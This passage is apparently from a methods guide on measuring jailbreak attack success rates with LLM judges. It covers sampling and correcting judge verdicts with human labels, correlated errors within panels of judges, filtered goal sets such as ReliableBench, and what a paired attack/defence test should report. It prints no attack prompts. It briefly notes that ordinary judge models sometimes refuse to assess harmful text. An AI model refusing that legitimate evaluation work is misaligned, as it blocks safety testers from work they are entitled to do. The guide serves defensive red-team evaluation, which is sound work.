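A random sample should include replies that the judge scored as safe. Reading only the flagged ones measures precision but can't reveal missed harm.

The tester can also sample flagged and unflagged replies separately. Suppose the judge flags 30 per cent of the 2,200 replies, and people read 100 flagged and 100 unflagged ones. They find successes in 60 of the flagged replies and 3 of the unflagged ones. The ASR is then 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.03, or about 20 per cent. The approximate interval is 16.2 to 24.0 per cent, slightly narrower than with a simple random sample of 200.

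The unflagged group needs more labels when a defence is strong. If the judge flags only 2 per cent of replies and people find no successes among 100 of the unflagged replies, up to about 3.6 per cent of the unflagged replies could still be successes. That would add up to 3.5 points to the ASR, more than the reported rate itself. The tester would need to label about 360 unflagged replies without finding a success to bring the possible addition below 1 point.

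Before seeing any results, the tester should also decide how to choose the sample. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most prediction-powered methods assume a sampling scheme that doesn't depend on earlier results. If a tester notices suspicious verdicts and labels more replies like them, the usual formulas may not hold. Newer methods allow some kinds of adaptive labelling, but a fixed plan is simpler.

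All of these corrections assume the human labels are correct. In a check by Gao, two people labelled 80 harmful replies that a judge had misjudged, and they disagreed on five. A review found that all five were harmful, and in two of them an opening refusal had misled the person who missed the harm. Labellers should therefore work separately, without seeing the judge's verdict, and somebody should review their disagreements.

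### Panels of judges

Adding more judges may not reduce the need for human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that its judges often made the same mistakes, and that averaging their scores did not produce a clear correlation with human ratings.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how much independent information a panel of judges provides. Its nine judges classified the logical relationship between two pieces of text. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A panel of *k* judges with average correlation *r* is equivalent to about *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) independent judges, which gives 2.18 for this panel. By this formula, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

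*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges predicting which of two answers people prefer provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Using different model families, instructions or training runs didn't eliminate the errors the judges shared. Neither paper tested judges of attack success, but the audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that they have the same problem.

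A tester can still use a panel by treating its majority verdict as a single judge's and correcting it with human labels. Disagreement within the panel can also show which replies or goals need a clearer definition of success. However, people should also review some replies on which the judges agree, because every judge may be wrong.

### Goals that are easier to judge

Another approach is to remove goals that judges often get wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* ranked its 100 goals by the judges' average accuracy and kept the best 41 as a benchmark called ReliableBench. Average accuracy was 70 per cent on these 41 goals, compared with 53 or 57 per cent on all 100.

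This gain may be smaller on new replies, because the same human labels served both to choose the goals and to measure the improvement. The 70 per cent figure comes from replies that another judge had already flagged, so a tester can't use it in the standard correction for an ordinary mixture of refusals and answers.

Removing 59 goals also changes what the ASR measures. If judges recognise propaganda less reliably than instructions for violence, the shorter list will contain less propaganda, and a defence that fails to stop propaganda will look better. ReliableBench is useful for comparing attacks on goals where the verdicts are more trustworthy, but the tester still needs human labels to measure risk on the excluded goals.

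The audit also produced JudgeStressTest, a set of 971 replies on which at most one of the audit's four judges was right. Developers can use it to find weaknesses in a new judge, but they should also test the judge on ordinary replies. A program that always gave the opposite of the four judges' majority verdict would score 100 per cent on JudgeStressTest but get most ordinary replies wrong.

### What a paired test should report

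*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports the share of real successes that each judge detects and the judge's false-positive rate, because false alarms inflate the ASR. Gao recommends reporting precision and sensitivity on a human-labelled part of the same data. Fiedler also recommends reporting *J*, the difference in *J* between the systems compared, and intervals for both. Readers can calculate all the point estimates if the underlying counts from a paired test are published.

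For each combination of attack, defence and target, the report should therefore include:

- **The rounds.** The number of rounds and separate battles, how many messages the defence blocked, and how many replies the judge flagged before and after filtering.
- **The attempts.** The number of attempts per goal, when an attack stops, and whether the ASR counts attempts or goals.
- **The human labels.** How the tester chose the sample, and how many labelled replies fall into each of the four groups: real success or not, flagged or not. The unfiltered and filtered replies need separate counts.
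- **The judge.** The model and version, its full instructions, the threshold for success, and the number of missing verdicts. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* used a judge model with reduced safety restrictions because ordinary models sometimes refuse to assess harmful text.
- **The result.** The uncorrected ASR, the corrected ASR, the method of correction, and an interval that includes uncertainty about the judge.
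- **Harmless requests.** The same counts for harmless requests, with people checking a sample of the verdicts on whether each answer was helpful.

Calculating the share of potent attacks that an output filter stopped requires the counts from both before and after filtering. Suppose the judge flags 45 per cent of unfiltered replies and 30 per cent of filtered ones, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 in both cases. Without correction, the output filter appears to have stopped a third of the potent attacks. The corrected rates are 40 and 20 per cent, which means it stopped half.
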